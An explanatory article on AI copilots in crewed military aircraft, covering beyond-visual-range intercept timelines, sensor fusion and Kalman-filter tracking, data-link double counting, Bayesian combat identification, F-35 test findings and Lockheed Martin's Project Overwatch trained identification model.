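# AI copilots in military aircraft: sensor fusion, threat ranking and decision speed compared with human crews

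## What does a combat aircrew have to work out, and what is an AI copilot?

An AI copilot is software, on board a crewed military aircraft or linked to it, that interprets data for the crew, advises them, or acts for them within set limits. Much air combat now takes place beyond visual range, so pilots learn about an opponent from instruments and radio reports. The case for an AI copilot starts with the need to turn that information into a decision while the two sides fly towards each other.

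*An Information Processing Classification of Beyond-Visual-Range Air Intercepts* (Houck, Whitaker and Kendall, 1993) analyses one such mission for the US Air Force, drawing on a retired fighter pilot and six serving instructors on the F-15C, a single-seat fighter. Two F-15Cs defend a target on the ground against two fighter-bombers escorted by four fighters. The sides close at about 20 nautical miles (37 km) a minute. A pilot who first detects the enemy at 50 nautical miles has two and a half minutes before the aircraft meet, and a minute and a half before the range falls to 20 nautical miles, roughly where the analysis places the start of the attack. These figures come from a single simulated scenario, and a pilot can gain time by turning away, but they indicate how quickly a crew has to reason.

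### One contact, from detection to decision

Suppose a mark appears on the leader's radar display. The US armed services share a list of radio code words, with separate terms for the steps that follow. In the U.S. Marine Corps' *Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025), CONTACT means only that a sensor has information at a stated position. The mark could be an enemy fighter, an airliner, another friendly aircraft or a false return, so the pilot first has to work out whether anything is there.

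The crew next has to work out where the contact is and how it is moving. A pilot can ask a controller for its bearing, range, altitude and aspect (roughly, which way it is pointing), but a single position is soon out of date. The crew needs a track, which is a running estimate of the contact's position, motion and identity, with some idea of how uncertain each of these is. The F-15C's radar display is a flat plot of direction against distance, with altitude and closing speed added as numbers. The pilot has to rebuild the three-dimensional layout mentally, which Houck and colleagues regard as the key to the whole task.

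The crew must then work out what the contact is. Until it is identified, it is called a BOGEY. The call DECLARE is a request for its identity, and the permitted answers include friendly, neutral, bandit, hostile, "unable" and "clean". "Clean" means that there is no sensor information on the group in question. A BANDIT is a contact positively identified as an enemy under the criteria for that theatre of war, but by definition the word does not imply any direction or authority to engage. Combat identification, which means deciding whether a contact is friendly, hostile or neutral and what type it is, is therefore formally separate from permission to shoot.

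Whether the contact is dangerous depends partly on what the crew is there to protect. An escort fighter with its radar on the F-15s is the more urgent danger to the F-15s, while the fighter-bombers are the greater danger to the target on the ground. Threat ranking means ordering contacts by how dangerous and how urgent each one is, and the crew can't do it from aircraft type alone.

Last, the crew has to choose what to do. COMMIT means intercepting the group, while ENGAGE is an order directing or authorising someone to fire, and the crew has many options between the two. The F-15s succeed if they shoot the bombers down, force them off course, or make them defend themselves and drop their bombs early, away from the target.

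In practice, these steps do not happen in a neat order. The enemy manoeuvres to confuse the crew, so every answer goes out of date. The wingman is working through the same questions with a different radar, and the leader has to reconcile two accounts that may conflict while flying the aircraft.

### What the sensors measure well and badly

Radar sends out radio pulses and picks up their echoes. The delay of the echo gives the range very accurately, and the shift in its frequency gives the closing speed, but radar measures direction less precisely. Houck and colleagues report that pilots trusted radar more than any other source, and that it was the only sensor they could control in real time. But other aircraft can detect or jam a radar's transmissions, and stealth shapes and coatings weaken the echo. *AESA radar and IRST against low observable threats*, a study of modern electronically steered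 radars, puts the detection range of a fighter's radar at about 50 nautical miles or more, and estimates that stealth cuts this to about a third or less. At the closing speed in the F-15C scenario, the aircraft would cover a third of 50 nautical miles in 50 seconds.

This loss has revived interest in infrared search and track, a sensor that detects heat and transmits nothing. It measures angles very well but range poorly or not at all, because there is no echo to time and a faint source nearby can look much like a strong one far away. Skaff (2013), Lockheed Martin's principal engineer for the pilot interface of its F-35 fighter, describes a remedy in which the radar is pointed along the infrared sensor's line of sight, so that the radar provides the range and the infrared sensor provides the angles.

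A radar warning receiver detects signals from other radars and gives the direction of each emitter (anything that sends out radio or radar signals that another aircraft can detect). It can often classify a radar from its frequency and pulse pattern, which narrows down the type of aircraft or missile site carrying it. A change in the signal may also show that a radar has stopped searching and begun to guide a missile. However, the receiver can only estimate distance roughly, from signal strength, and it cannot detect an opponent who keeps the radar switched off. Classification also depends on stored data. According to *F-35 Mission Systems Design, Development, and Verification* (Lemons, Carrington and colleagues, 2018), the F-35's electronic warfare system compares the signals it receives with a data file of known emitters, supplied from intelligence products before the mission.

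A crew can also check another aircraft's identity with an "identification friend or foe" set, which transmits a coded query that a friendly transponder answers with the correct reply. A valid reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a neutral aircraft or a friendly one with a broken transponder may not reply either.

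Data links are radio networks that carry tracks and measurements from other aircraft, ships and ground stations. They let a pilot see beyond the range of the aircraft's own sensors, or leave the radar off and use someone else's. But they also pass on the sender's mistakes, and one enemy aircraft reported by two friendly ones may show up as two. Duplicate tracks were a serious problem for the F-35. Lemons and colleagues, engineers at Lockheed Martin, write that the last few software versions of the development phase were aimed at reducing display clutter.

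Even when everything works, the crew never receives the opponent's true position and speed. *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an article by a former Spanish EF-18 pilot for the NATO-affiliated Joint Air Power Competence Centre, stresses that such data are hard to obtain in combat and not always accurate. Human pilots have to infer the true values, and so will any software that takes over the job.

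### Why separate displays overload a crew

In the F-15C of the early 1990s, the radar display sat on the left of the cockpit and the warning receiver on the right, with navigation and aircraft status spread around them. Each display showed part of the picture in its own format, and the pilot had to decide which symbol on one matched which mark on the other. Suppose that all six enemy aircraft in the scenario show on the radar, and that the four escorts also show on the warning receiver. The four warnings could then be matched to the six radar marks in 360 ways. The pilot can use direction to rule out most of these at once, but has to do it again when the formation turns.

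A second crew member helps but doesn't remove the problem. A weapon systems officer on the F-15E, the two-seat version, told Skaff that one display showed radar, another electronic warfare and a third the data link. The officer scanned all three, adjusted the controls, built a mental picture and described it to the pilot. The four officers in a formation then compared their pictures by voice. Experienced officers did this extremely well, but gaining that experience took hundreds of hours. Lemons and colleagues recall that pilots also spent minutes setting up radar scans and adjusting tilt, gain and refresh rates. A fight may last two and a half minutes from first detection, so those adjustments would take up most of it.

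The next step was to put everything on one screen, which created a new problem. Skaff recalls flying the F-16 as a new pilot against fighters that had just received a data link, which drew every track, friend or foe, on top of the radar picture. Their pilots stared at the screen and lost the fight going on outside the canopy. The F-16 pilots joked afterwards that their opponents "died with more SA [situation awareness] than anyone". Skaff uses this anecdote to argue for the F-35's approach, in which software merges the reports and also controls the sensors. But the manufacturer is not the only source for the underlying complaint, as the Air Force's own analysis of the F-15C had described the same burden twenty years earlier.

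Merging sensor data does not make the work light either. According to SLDinfo's *Shaping a Manageable Workload for the Pilot*, the F-35's designers first aimed for a "low workload" but concluded that this was unrealistic in a dense target area with modern threats. They settled for a workload that one person could manage.

### What the word "copilot" covers

Software can take over different parts of this chain. One part is sensor fusion, which combines the sensors' reports into one estimate of what is present, where it is and how it moves. The F-35's main display shows the result as red diamonds for enemies, green circles for friends and yellow squares for suspects. The pilot still decides what to do about them.

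Software can also make recommendations. It might put the same red diamond at the top of a list of threats, or propose a turn. In 2022, the former EF-18 pilot writing for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre thought this was the most likely development. A human would fly the aircraft while the AI diagnosed threats, gave warnings and suggested possible defensive manoeuvres.

Finally, it can act. Flight control computers already override pilots to keep the aircraft within certain limits, and the same article discusses whether an AI should take the controls without asking when it could respond to a critical danger faster than the pilot. The concept for Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, goes further, with the AI flying the aircraft while the pilot chooses the engagement strategy, the order of targets and the weapon.

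These roles overlap. The F-35's fusion software points the sensors without the pilot's involvement, so a system that only builds the picture is already acting in a small way. Colouring a symbol red is close to giving advice. The F-35 also has a rules-of-engagement assistant. The pilot programs in the conditions for declaring a contact's identity, and the software checks when the sensor evidence and its confidence have met them. This could count as either picture-building or recommending.

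People often use the term "AI copilot" for two other kinds of military software as well. One is planning tools, which help headquarters staff compare courses of action, or proposed plans for which aircraft and equipment do what, and when. These staff are not in a cockpit closing on an enemy. The other is software that flies an uncrewed aircraft, which has no crew on board to assist. Claims about the speed or skill of either kind do not automatically apply to a copilot that assists a crew in flight.

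### Conventional software and trained models

Much of the software now flying is not what most people mean by "AI". In rule-based software, an engineer writes the conditions, such as "if the signal has this frequency and this pulse pattern, label it as that radar". Statistical software weighs uncertain measurements against each other using formulas that engineers have chosen. In a trained model, the decisive rules come from a learning procedure rather than an engineer. The procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the model's outputs fit a set of examples or, in reinforcement learning, until its actions earn a high score in simulation.

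The F-35's sensor fusion, as Lemons and colleagues described it in 2018, fits the conventional description. The software determines whether a new report belongs to an existing track, updates the estimates of position, velocity and identity, and keeps a measure of the track's accuracy (its covariance). About once a second, it checks which tracks still lack information and directs the sensors to collect it. This process is sophisticated, but nothing in their account requires a trained model.

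This difference affects how far a crew can rely on the result. An engineer can inspect a written rule and work out what it will do with a given input. Much of the assurance for a trained model has to come from testing it on many cases, and gaps or deliberate corruption in its training data can lead to bad decisions. Conventional software can also fail because a rule is wrong or an emitter file is out of date, but those errors are usually easier to trace to a line of code or a file entry.

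### In the loop and on the loop

When software does more than display information, someone has to decide what it may do without human approval. A system with a human in the loop acts only after a person approves, while a system with a human on the loop acts unless a supervising person stops it.

US policy on weapons uses related categories. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that under Pentagon Directive 3000.09, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific target groups that a human operator has selected. The primer equates this with having a human in the loop. A human on the loop can monitor the weapon and halt its engagement. When the human is out of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets with no further human intervention. These loop terms match the directive's categories only approximately, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's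 Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. That article was published in July 2026, after a White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

The same article shows that the label can depend as much on how people run a machine as on what it can do. Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on whether to attack, which puts the human in the loop. A crewed aircraft can also combine the arrangements, with software that points the radar without asking and a missile that fires only with the pilot's consent. People disagree about which functions should require consent, most sharply where asking for it slows the response. Consent is also a limited check, because a pilot who approves a shot at a red diamond is relying on the software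 that made it red.

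## How does an aircraft combine its sensors into one picture?

The simplest way to combine sensors is to draw all their reports on one screen. In the F-15C scenario, if the radar detects all six enemy aircraft, the warning receiver picks up the four escorts and a data link reports all six again, the screen shows sixteen symbols for six aircraft. By 2013, according to Skaff, most "fourth-generation" fighters (the generation before the F-22 and F-35) put several sensors on one display in this way. Some also merged symbols that seemed to match, but their pilots still had to control the sensors themselves.

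Sensor fusion software combines sensor reports before anything reaches the pilot's screen. It keeps a list of tracks, one for each object it has detected. For each new report, it works out which track the report belongs to and how far to adjust that track. If it does this correctly, the pilot sees one symbol per object.

### Predicting, testing and assigning

A sensor's angular error matters more the further away the target is. At 80 km, an error of 1 degree shifts a contact sideways by about 1,396 m, while an error of 0.1 degree shifts it by about 140 m. Suppose that a fighter's radar has the first error and its infrared sensor the second. (These numbers are invented, like the others in this example. Each error is one standard deviation, so about two-thirds of measurements fall within it.)

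The cycle begins with a prediction. Say an enemy fighter is crossing the line of sight at 250 m a second, and its track gives its position to within 140 m and its speed to within 20 m a second. If no sensor reports it for ten seconds, the software moves the track forward by 2,500 m. The speed error produces a further position error of 200 m, which combines with the original 140 m to give an uncertainty of about 244 m. This assumes the fighter has flown straight. If it had begun a hard 5 g turn at the start of the gap, it would now be about 2 km from the predicted point. Designers add extra uncertainty to allow for turns, but if they add too much, the prediction is no longer much use.

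Next, the software tests which new reports could belong to the track by comparing each report's distance from the prediction with the uncertainty of both. For an infrared report, the combined uncertainty is about 281 m (the square root of 244² + 140²). The software commonly accepts any report within three times that figure, or about 840 m here, a region engineers call the gate. The gate for a radar report is much wider, about 4.3 km to either side, because the radar's sideways error is so large. Two fighters flying 2 km apart could both fall inside it, so the radar's direction measurement alone might not show which one a report came from.

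Several reports often fall inside several gates. Suppose the software predicts fighter A at 0 m and fighter B 600 m to its right, and two infrared reports place aircraft at 500 m and 1,100 m. The first report is closest to B. If the software gives it to B, it can't match the second report to either fighter, because that report is too far from A and B already has one. The software would then open a track for a third fighter, and A would get no update. If it assigns both reports together, it can give the first to A and the second to B, which explains both reports with two aircraft. This is usually the better explanation, but a third fighter may really have appeared.

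### Updating the estimate

Once a report has a track, the software has to work out how far to move the estimate towards it. The standard method is the Kalman filter. Musick and Malhotra (2006), in *Sensor Management for Fighter Applications*, a summary of eleven years of US Air Force research, describe it as the basis of most tracking systems. The new estimate is the prediction plus a fraction of the difference between the measurement and the prediction. That fraction is large when the prediction is the more uncertain of the two, and small when the measurement is. For a single quantity, such as sideways position:

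new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), where K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance of the prediction (its standard deviation squared) and R is the variance of the measurement.

Suppose only the radar has detected a fighter, and its sideways position is uncertain by 1,396 m. The infrared sensor then places it 500 m further right, with an uncertainty of 140 m. The radar's error is about ten times larger, so its variance is about a hundred times larger, and K is about 100/101, or 0.99. The estimate moves 495 m to the right and its uncertainty falls to about 139 m. Averaging the two measurements, each weighted by the inverse of its variance, gives the same answer.

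The radar supplies the range but hardly improves the sideways position, which the infrared sensor alone would have given to 140 m. If that range is accurate to 50 m, the two sensors together locate the fighter to about 139 m by 50 m, compared with 1,396 m by 50 m for the radar alone.

All this depends on the error figures being right. If the infrared sensor is misaligned by 1 degree and nobody has noticed, the filter still gives it 99% of the weight. The estimate ends up nearly 1.4 km off, while the software calculates an uncertainty of 139 m.

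Musick and Malhotra describe other conditions in which the method fails. A Kalman filter represents a target's position as a single bell curve. Radar echoes from a low-flying aircraft can also bounce off the surface, which may leave two plausible positions. A single curve can then put the best estimate between them, where there is no aircraft. Many systems also treated targets as independent, which lost information when aircraft crossed or flew close together. The filter also needs each report matched to the correct track first, and matching easily fails when the signal is weak.

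### Opening and dropping tracks

A report that fits no existing track may come from a new aircraft or be a false alarm. Software can wait for more evidence, such as three detections in five looks, before it shows the pilot anything. Suppose a false alarm turns up in the same place in 10% of looks. Software that opened a track after a single detection would open a false one in 41% of five-look periods, compared with less than 1% under the three-in-five rule.

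The same rule also delays the confirmation of real aircraft. If the radar detects a real fighter in only 70% of looks, the rule still hasn't confirmed it after five looks in 16% of cases. At one look a second, the two sides in the F-15C scenario would close by about 3 km during those five looks. Dropping tracks involves a similar trade-off, because dropping one after a single missed look loses real aircraft, while waiting too long leaves symbols on the screen for aircraft that have gone.

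### Choosing what to measure next

The last step is to use the sensors to collect whatever information is still missing. Musick and Malhotra argue that pilots can no longer plan these measurements themselves. In the early 1990s, most aircraft ran largely fixed sensing schedules. Designers who wanted more flexibility often wrote ad hoc rules, which could fail badly when the situation differed slightly from the one the designers had assumed.

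Their project tried a more general method. The software calculates how much each possible measurement should reduce uncertainty about the target, which they call "discrimination gain", and uses this to allocate the sensors. In the example above, a radar look at a fighter that only the infrared sensor has detected would have a high gain because the fighter's range is unknown. A second look a moment later would add little, and the radar could be more useful elsewhere.

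### The F-35's fusion engine

The F-35 runs the same kind of cycle. Lemons and colleagues describe position and velocity estimates that come with a covariance, as a Kalman filter's do, but they don't name the filter. The reports come from five systems on the aircraft: the radar, the electronic warfare system, an infrared targeting sensor with a laser rangefinder, six infrared cameras that together cover every direction, and a communications suite that also handles navigation and identification queries.

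Aviation Today reported an example that Thomas Frey, Lockheed Martin's chief scientist for information fusion, gave at a 2018 conference. With 35 aircraft nearby, the infrared sensor might detect all 35 but would give only their directions. The electronic warfare system might pick up 22 of them, and only six might be within the radar's field of view. The fusion engine combines these reports with data from other aircraft and the ground, and shows the pilot 35 contacts in one picture. It also gives a confidence percentage for each determination.

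In this example, the jet's own radar gives no range for 29 of the 35 aircraft. One way to get it is triangulation, in which two jets measure the direction of the same target and software finds where the lines cross. Frey said that the F-35 does this automatically. Two jets 20 km apart, each with the 0.1-degree sensor from the earlier example, could fix the range of a target 80 km away to within about 800 m. That is much less precise than the radar's 50 m, but neither jet has to transmit a radar signal that the target could detect.

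The software keeps one model of air targets and another of surface targets, and puts ambiguous objects in both. Once a second, each model ranks its tracks and lists the position or identity information they still lack. A scheduler then chooses a sensor and a mode to collect that information, while leaving time for the sensors to search for new targets. According to Aviation Today, a nearby target gets high priority because the pilot will soon have to make a decision about it, and pilots can also ask the system to concentrate on particular targets. Lockheed Martin has also tested a trained model for identifying targets, in Project Overwatch.

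### Sharing tracks without counting them twice

F-35s exchange tracks over the Multifunction Advanced Data Link (MADL), which connects a group of four aircraft. Each message includes an estimate and its covariance, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, so the receiving jet can calculate how much weight to give it.

But sharing data can make the software overconfident. Suppose that jets A and B each measure a fighter's sideways position to within 140 m. B combines A's measurement with its own and correctly calculates an uncertainty of 99 m. If B sends this result back and A combines it with its own measurement as if it were fresh evidence, A will calculate an uncertainty of about 81 m. That figure is too low because it counts A's measurement twice, and each further exchange would shrink it again without any new measurement. The same can happen with identity, where A's weak guess that a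 contact is hostile can come back from B and be mistaken for independent confirmation.

Frey says the remedy is for each F-35 to send out only "Tier 1" data, which it has measured with its own sensors. The combined picture, "Tier 3", also includes what Frey calls "rumors" from other aircraft, so the jet uses it but doesn't pass it on. This breaks the loop, but it can't remove every shared error. If two jets carry the same faulty file of known emitters, they may both misidentify a radar in the same way, and their agreement is then very little evidence that they are right. Successive messages about one track also rest largely on the same measurements, so the receiving software still has to avoid treating them as independent. Frey said that tests of firing missiles blind, using shared target data, had succeeded, but Aviation Today doesn't report the number of shots or the test conditions.

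Exchanging data with older aircraft is harder. They use Link 16, a common military data link, and their software may interpret a message differently from the F-35's. Greg Lemons of Lockheed Martin told Aviation Today that this can happen even when the sender follows the Link 16 standard. To check for such errors, the F-35 team flew with a receiving unit on board to see what other aircraft would receive.

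### Duplicate tracks and display clutter

Sharing data also makes duplicate tracks more likely. If a data-link report is four seconds old but the software treats it as current, a fighter crossing at 250 m a second will appear 1,000 m behind its true position. That is outside the 840 m gate, so the software opens a second track for the same aircraft. Widening the gate would prevent this, but the software might then merge two fighters flying close together into one symbol. A pilot may well prefer the duplicate, because merging can hide a real enemy.

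Triangulation can produce false tracks. When two jets each measure the directions of two targets, the lines cross at up to four points, and only two of them are aircraft. The software needs a range measurement or a third jet to identify the real ones.

Lemons and colleagues call the amount and detail of MADL data one of the largest challenges in designing the fusion software. The company revised the software to reduce clutter and tested it on the ground, where it could link several laboratories to simulate a group of F-35s working together. Fusion also made faults harder to trace, because a merged picture hides which sensor caused an error. SLDinfo's *The F-35 and Advanced Sensor Fusion* (2012) describes a control that engineers added so test pilots could select a single sensor.

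Lemons and colleagues do not report how many duplicates remained. As evidence of the aircraft's performance, they cite the F-35's 20-to-1 kill ratio in simulated combat at the 2017 Red Flag exercise. Stealth, tactics and pilot skill all contributed to that ratio, so it is weak evidence of how well the fusion works.

### What independent testers found

The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), which reports on weapons independently of the programmes that develop them, has been much more critical. In 2015 the Marine Corps declared its first F-35s ready for operations with a software version called Block 2B. DOT&E listed fusion among that version's deficiencies and judged that in combat the jets would need outside controllers to help them avoid threats and find targets.

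The programme had already moved the same immature software onto new processors, as Block 3i, and begun flight-testing it in May 2014. DOT&E reported in its 2016 review that the programme had ended development flights of Block 3i in October 2015 despite continuing problems with sensor fusion and stability. The programme had to resume the work a few months later, and the next release was more stable.

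*F-35 Continues to Stumble*, an article by POGO, a watchdog group that opposes much of the programme's management, quotes the test office's findings on duplicate targets. When the radar and the infrared targeting sensor detected the same target, the display would show two. The link between aircraft also split targets and sometimes dropped them. Some pilots switched sensors off to remove the extra symbols, which the test office called "unacceptable for combat". Switching off a sensor defeats the purpose of fusion because the pilot also loses that sensor's data.

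These findings concern software that is about ten years old. Later versions may well have fixed many of the faults, but there is little public evidence of how well they did so. In its 2017 review, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, DOT&E expected development to end with many deficiencies still open in Block 3F, the version meant to provide full combat capability. DOT&E (2024) assesses the operational tests that followed, but the released version blacks out many of its findings on combat effectiveness.

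The parts that remain legible show how hard it is to test a fused picture realistically. Nobody could fire live missiles at crewed aircraft, so in the open-air trials a computer model inserted simulated missile tracks into the F-35's systems. The model assumed perfect tracking accuracy and generated a radar track even when the radar was on standby. The test office concluded that the threat warnings were very probably much better than they would be in combat, and that this sometimes skewed the results in the F-35's favour. In the anti-ship trials, the Navy did not provide the ships' true positions, so analysts couldn't compare them precisely with what the F-35s had displayed.

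### The state of the upgrade

The F-35 programme is now replacing the aircraft's main mission computers, memory system and cockpit displays. This upgrade, Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), is meant to support Block 4, a wider set of improvements that includes new electronic warfare capabilities. *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes years of rising costs and delays in Block 4.

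By the end of September 2025, the manufacturer had delivered 158 jets with TR-3, and none of those delivered to the US services was capable of combat. These figures come from DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, the test office's fiscal 2025 review, which The Aviationist, a military aviation site, reported in March 2026. To make the new computers stable enough for delivery, the programme had disabled some combat functions that already worked on older jets. The latest TR-3 software was unsuitable for operational testing, which the testers planned to begin with the next version. A year earlier, DOT&E had expected that testing to start in mid to late fiscal 2026, about two years after deliveries began.

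Jets with the previous computers also had software problems. Testers halted work on these jets' latest software in February 2024 because of serious deficiencies and poor stability, and dedicated operational testing did not begin until September 2025. During that fiscal year, testers filed 17 deficiency reports, six of them in the most severe category. Many of the reports concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions.

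The review covers the mission software as a whole and doesn't assess fusion separately. But instability anywhere in the mission systems can force a pilot to reset them in flight, which DOT&E warns could have severe consequences in combat. The maintenance system can't log these resets automatically and pilots have tended to under-report them, so the reliability figures don't show how often they happen.

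## How does the machine identify a contact and rank threats?

A track can be accurate to within 140 m without identifying the contact. A single clue, such as a radar emission or a missing transponder reply, is rarely enough to identify it, so the software has to combine several clues to estimate the probability that the contact is hostile. The usual method is Bayes' rule, which starts from how common hostile contacts are and adjusts that figure for each new piece of evidence.

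### What one flag is worth

Suppose that 2% of the contacts in an area are hostile. A classifier (software that assigns a contact to a category) flags 95% of the hostile contacts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 contacts, it flags 19 of the 20 hostile ones and 49 of the 980 others. A flagged contact therefore has about a 28% chance (19 out of 68) of being hostile.

If a classifier labels 95% of both hostile and harmless contacts correctly, and harmless contacts outnumber hostile ones by 49 to 1, a contact it labels hostile has only a 28% chance of being hostile. Among 1,000 contacts, it would flag 19 of the 20 hostile ones, but also 49 of the 980 harmless ones. A pilot who has heard only that the classifier is "95% accurate" might expect the chance to be much higher.

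Now a second classifier with the same error rates checks the 68 flagged contacts, using different evidence. It flags about 18 of the 19 hostile contacts but only two or three of the 49 others. A contact that both classifiers flag has about an 88% chance of being hostile.

The same calculation is shorter with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of a flag if hostile ÷ chance of a flag if not)

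The odds start at 1 to 49. Each flag multiplies them by 95/5, or 19, so they are 19 to 49 after one flag and 361 to 49 after two.

The share of contacts assumed to be hostile before any flag matters as much as the sensor. If 30% of contacts were hostile, a single flag would give an 89% chance of hostility, slightly more than two flags give when 2% are hostile. The sensor can't measure this share, so it has to come from intelligence or from someone's guess about who is flying that day.

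### Why a shared flaw spoils the second flag

The jump from 28% to 88% is valid only if the two classifiers make their mistakes independently. Two classifiers that rely on the same faulty emitter file will share its mistakes, just as two F-35s would. In the extreme case, the second classifier flags the same 68 contacts, 19 of them hostile, and the true chance stays at 28%, but software that assumes independence will still display 88%.

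Partial overlap in false alarms also makes a double flag much less reliable. If the second classifier repeats 60% of the first one's false alarms, instead of 5%, about 18 hostile contacts and 29 others will have both flags. A contact with both flags then has a 38% chance of being hostile. Testing each classifier separately would not reveal the problem, because each could still flag 95% of hostile contacts and 5% of the others. Testers would have to run both on the same contacts and count how often they are both wrong.

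Engineers have long known that the clues used to identify a contact can depend on each other. Butler, Baker and colleagues (2003), in *Combat Air Identification Fusion Algorithm*, built a network that represents these dependencies. NATO's standard for combining identification data, *STANAG 4162* (2009, since replaced by a newer edition), has a chapter on them. In both cases, someone still has to find out what the dependencies are.

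Combining classifiers can make identification more accurate. In a simulation from India, Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026), in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, trained three classifiers to recognise eight kinds of aircraft and missile from their motion and the strength of their radar echo. On one-second samples, the classifiers were right 81%, 76% and 74% of the time, and combining them with a standard rule raised accuracy to 84%. If their errors had been independent, even a simple majority vote would have reached about 87%. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains that voting works because uncorrelated errors tend to cancel out, and that with correlated errors a vote can be worse than the average voter. The three classifiers' errors were probably correlated to some extent because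 all three used the same simulated tracks.

The most serious confusion was between bombers and airliners. In the simulation, both had similar radar echoes and flew at 75 to 105 m a second, far below an airliner's cruising speed. Bhutia and colleagues therefore let the software answer "bomber or airliner" when it could not separate them. Wrong answers on bombers fell from 475 samples to 251, and overall accuracy reached 88%, compared with 85% for the standard rule over the same period. They counted "bomber or airliner" as correct for either aircraft, so part of the gain probably comes from accepting less specific answers. Such an answer may still be what a pilot needs, since confidently labelling a bomber an airliner could be fatal.

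### From a probability to a label

The crew's display usually needs a label such as "hostile" or "neutral", and a probability alone doesn't determine which one. Bodenmüller's *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* describes how the standard military process turns probabilities into a label. Each source makes a declaration, for example that a transponder gave a valid reply. The software uses a table that engineers prepared in advance to look up how probable that declaration would be for each kind of object. It converts these probabilities into categories that all the sources share, such as "enemy military" or "neutral civil", and multiplies the results from the different sources together. It then applies the "force mix ratio", the expected share of each category in the area, which corresponds to the 2% in the example.

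In the last step, the software uses a table in which people have assigned a loss to each possible mistake. For each label, it multiplies the loss from each mistake by the probability of that mistake and adds up the results. It then proposes the label with the lowest total.

In a hypothetical example, the contact has a 28% chance of being hostile. In peacetime, calling a harmless aircraft hostile carries a penalty of 100, because it could lead to the shooting down of an airliner, and calling a hostile aircraft neutral carries a penalty of 50. The expected penalty is 0.72 × 100 = 72 for "hostile" and 0.28 × 50 = 14 for "neutral", so the software proposes "neutral". In wartime, commanders raise the penalty for missing an enemy to 300. The expected penalty for "neutral" rises to 84, above the 72 for "hostile", so the label changes to "hostile" even though the contact's behavior and the sensor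 data are the same.

Bodenmüller describes separate loss tables for different states of alert, and the real tables also contain labels such as "suspect" and "assumed friend", which would make the jump between labels less abrupt. But a pilot who sees "hostile" still needs to know which table is in use. This is also one reason Bodenmüller prefers systems to exchange the underlying probabilities. A system that receives only the final label can't recover the evidence behind it.

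A correct label can also end up on the wrong aircraft. Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, gives the example of an enemy and a civilian aircraft whose tracks cross. If the software can't distinguish them after they separate, Farrell's method attaches the combined, uncertain identity to both. If later evidence shows that one is civilian, the software can infer that the other is the enemy. Software that kept the old labels would have an even chance of swapping them.

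### Project Overwatch

The methods above use formulas that engineers wrote to combine evidence. In February, Lockheed Martin (2026) announced that an F-35 had flown with a trained model for combat identification. In the test, Project Overwatch, the model resolved ambiguities among emitters and put its own identification on the pilot's display. The company says this was the first time a tactical AI model had done so in flight.

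Breaking Defense's *Lockheed test-flies F-35 with artificial intelligence to quickly ID unknown contacts* (2026) reports that the AI model was small enough to run on the jet's own computers and that Lockheed Martin paid for the work itself. According to Trimble's *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates AI-Trained Fix For F-35 Combat ID*, the company deliberately fed the fusion system confusing inputs. A spokesperson quoted in Trevithick's *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses* (2026) said the pilot saw both the existing system's identification and the model's. The Jerusalem Post reported that the pilot remained responsible for the final decision.

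After the flight, engineers used an automated tool to label new emitters, retrained the model within minutes to recognise them, and loaded the new version for the next flight. An Air Force unit in Florida, the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, currently analyses unfamiliar signals from around the world and sends out updated data files. Breaking Defense reports that this process can take months for older aircraft but only hours for a growing number of systems. Retraining is only one step in that process, and, as Trevithick points out, nobody has published how long the engineers took to get the data off the jet and the new model back onto it.

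Lockheed Martin states in the release that the model reduced the delay in the pilot's decisions, but does not say by how much, how many emitters were involved, or how often the model was wrong. The flight is good evidence that a trained model can run inside an F-35's fusion system and deliver an answer to the pilot, but it provides no evidence that this answer is right more often than the existing system's. The company calls the model's identification "independent", but if both systems analyse the same received signal, a flaw in that signal could cause errors in both.

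### Signals that the software has never met

Retraining between flights matters because opponents can change their signals. Trevithick recalls an account by Craig Andrle, who commanded an F-35 wing that patrolled NATO's eastern flank after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The pilots were looking at an SA-20, a Russian surface-to-air missile system that intelligence had already reported there. The jet did not identify it, possibly because the SA-20's radar was in a mode reserved for wartime that nobody had recorded before. The F-35 flagged the object, staff on the ground updated and reloaded the data, and NATO aircraft could then identify the system.

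In that case, the existing software at least left the contact unidentified. A trained classifier can do worse, because it ordinarily divides 100% probability among the categories in its training data and so has to label a new radar as one of those. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) describes the alternative, a classifier that must identify the emitters it was trained on and label all others "unknown". *Design Principles of Zero-Shot Self-Supervised Unknown Emitter Detectors* (2025) treats identifying known emitters and detecting unknown ones as separate problems, because designers have no examples of the signals the software should reject.

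The simplest approach is to answer "unknown" whenever the best match falls below a threshold set by the designer. With a 90% threshold, the software may reject a familiar radar whose signal is faint or distorted, while at 60% it may give a new radar the name of an old one it resembles. Even when "unknown" is correct, the pilot still has a decision to make. Breaking Defense notes that a novel signal could come from an entirely new threat or from a well-known radar that has switched modes.

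Faint signals are harder to identify. White, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *BladeSEI*, recorded radar pulses from 12 radio transmitters of the same model and batch, and trained classifiers to tell them apart by tiny differences in their hardware. This is harder than distinguishing one type of radar from another, so the results don't predict how well Overwatch would do. When the signal was about 300 times stronger than the noise, the best classifier scored above 0.98 out of 1. When it was ten times stronger, the best classifier scored 0.71 on a plain pulse and 0.57 on one that swept across frequencies. When signal and noise were equally strong, every classifier was close to guessing.

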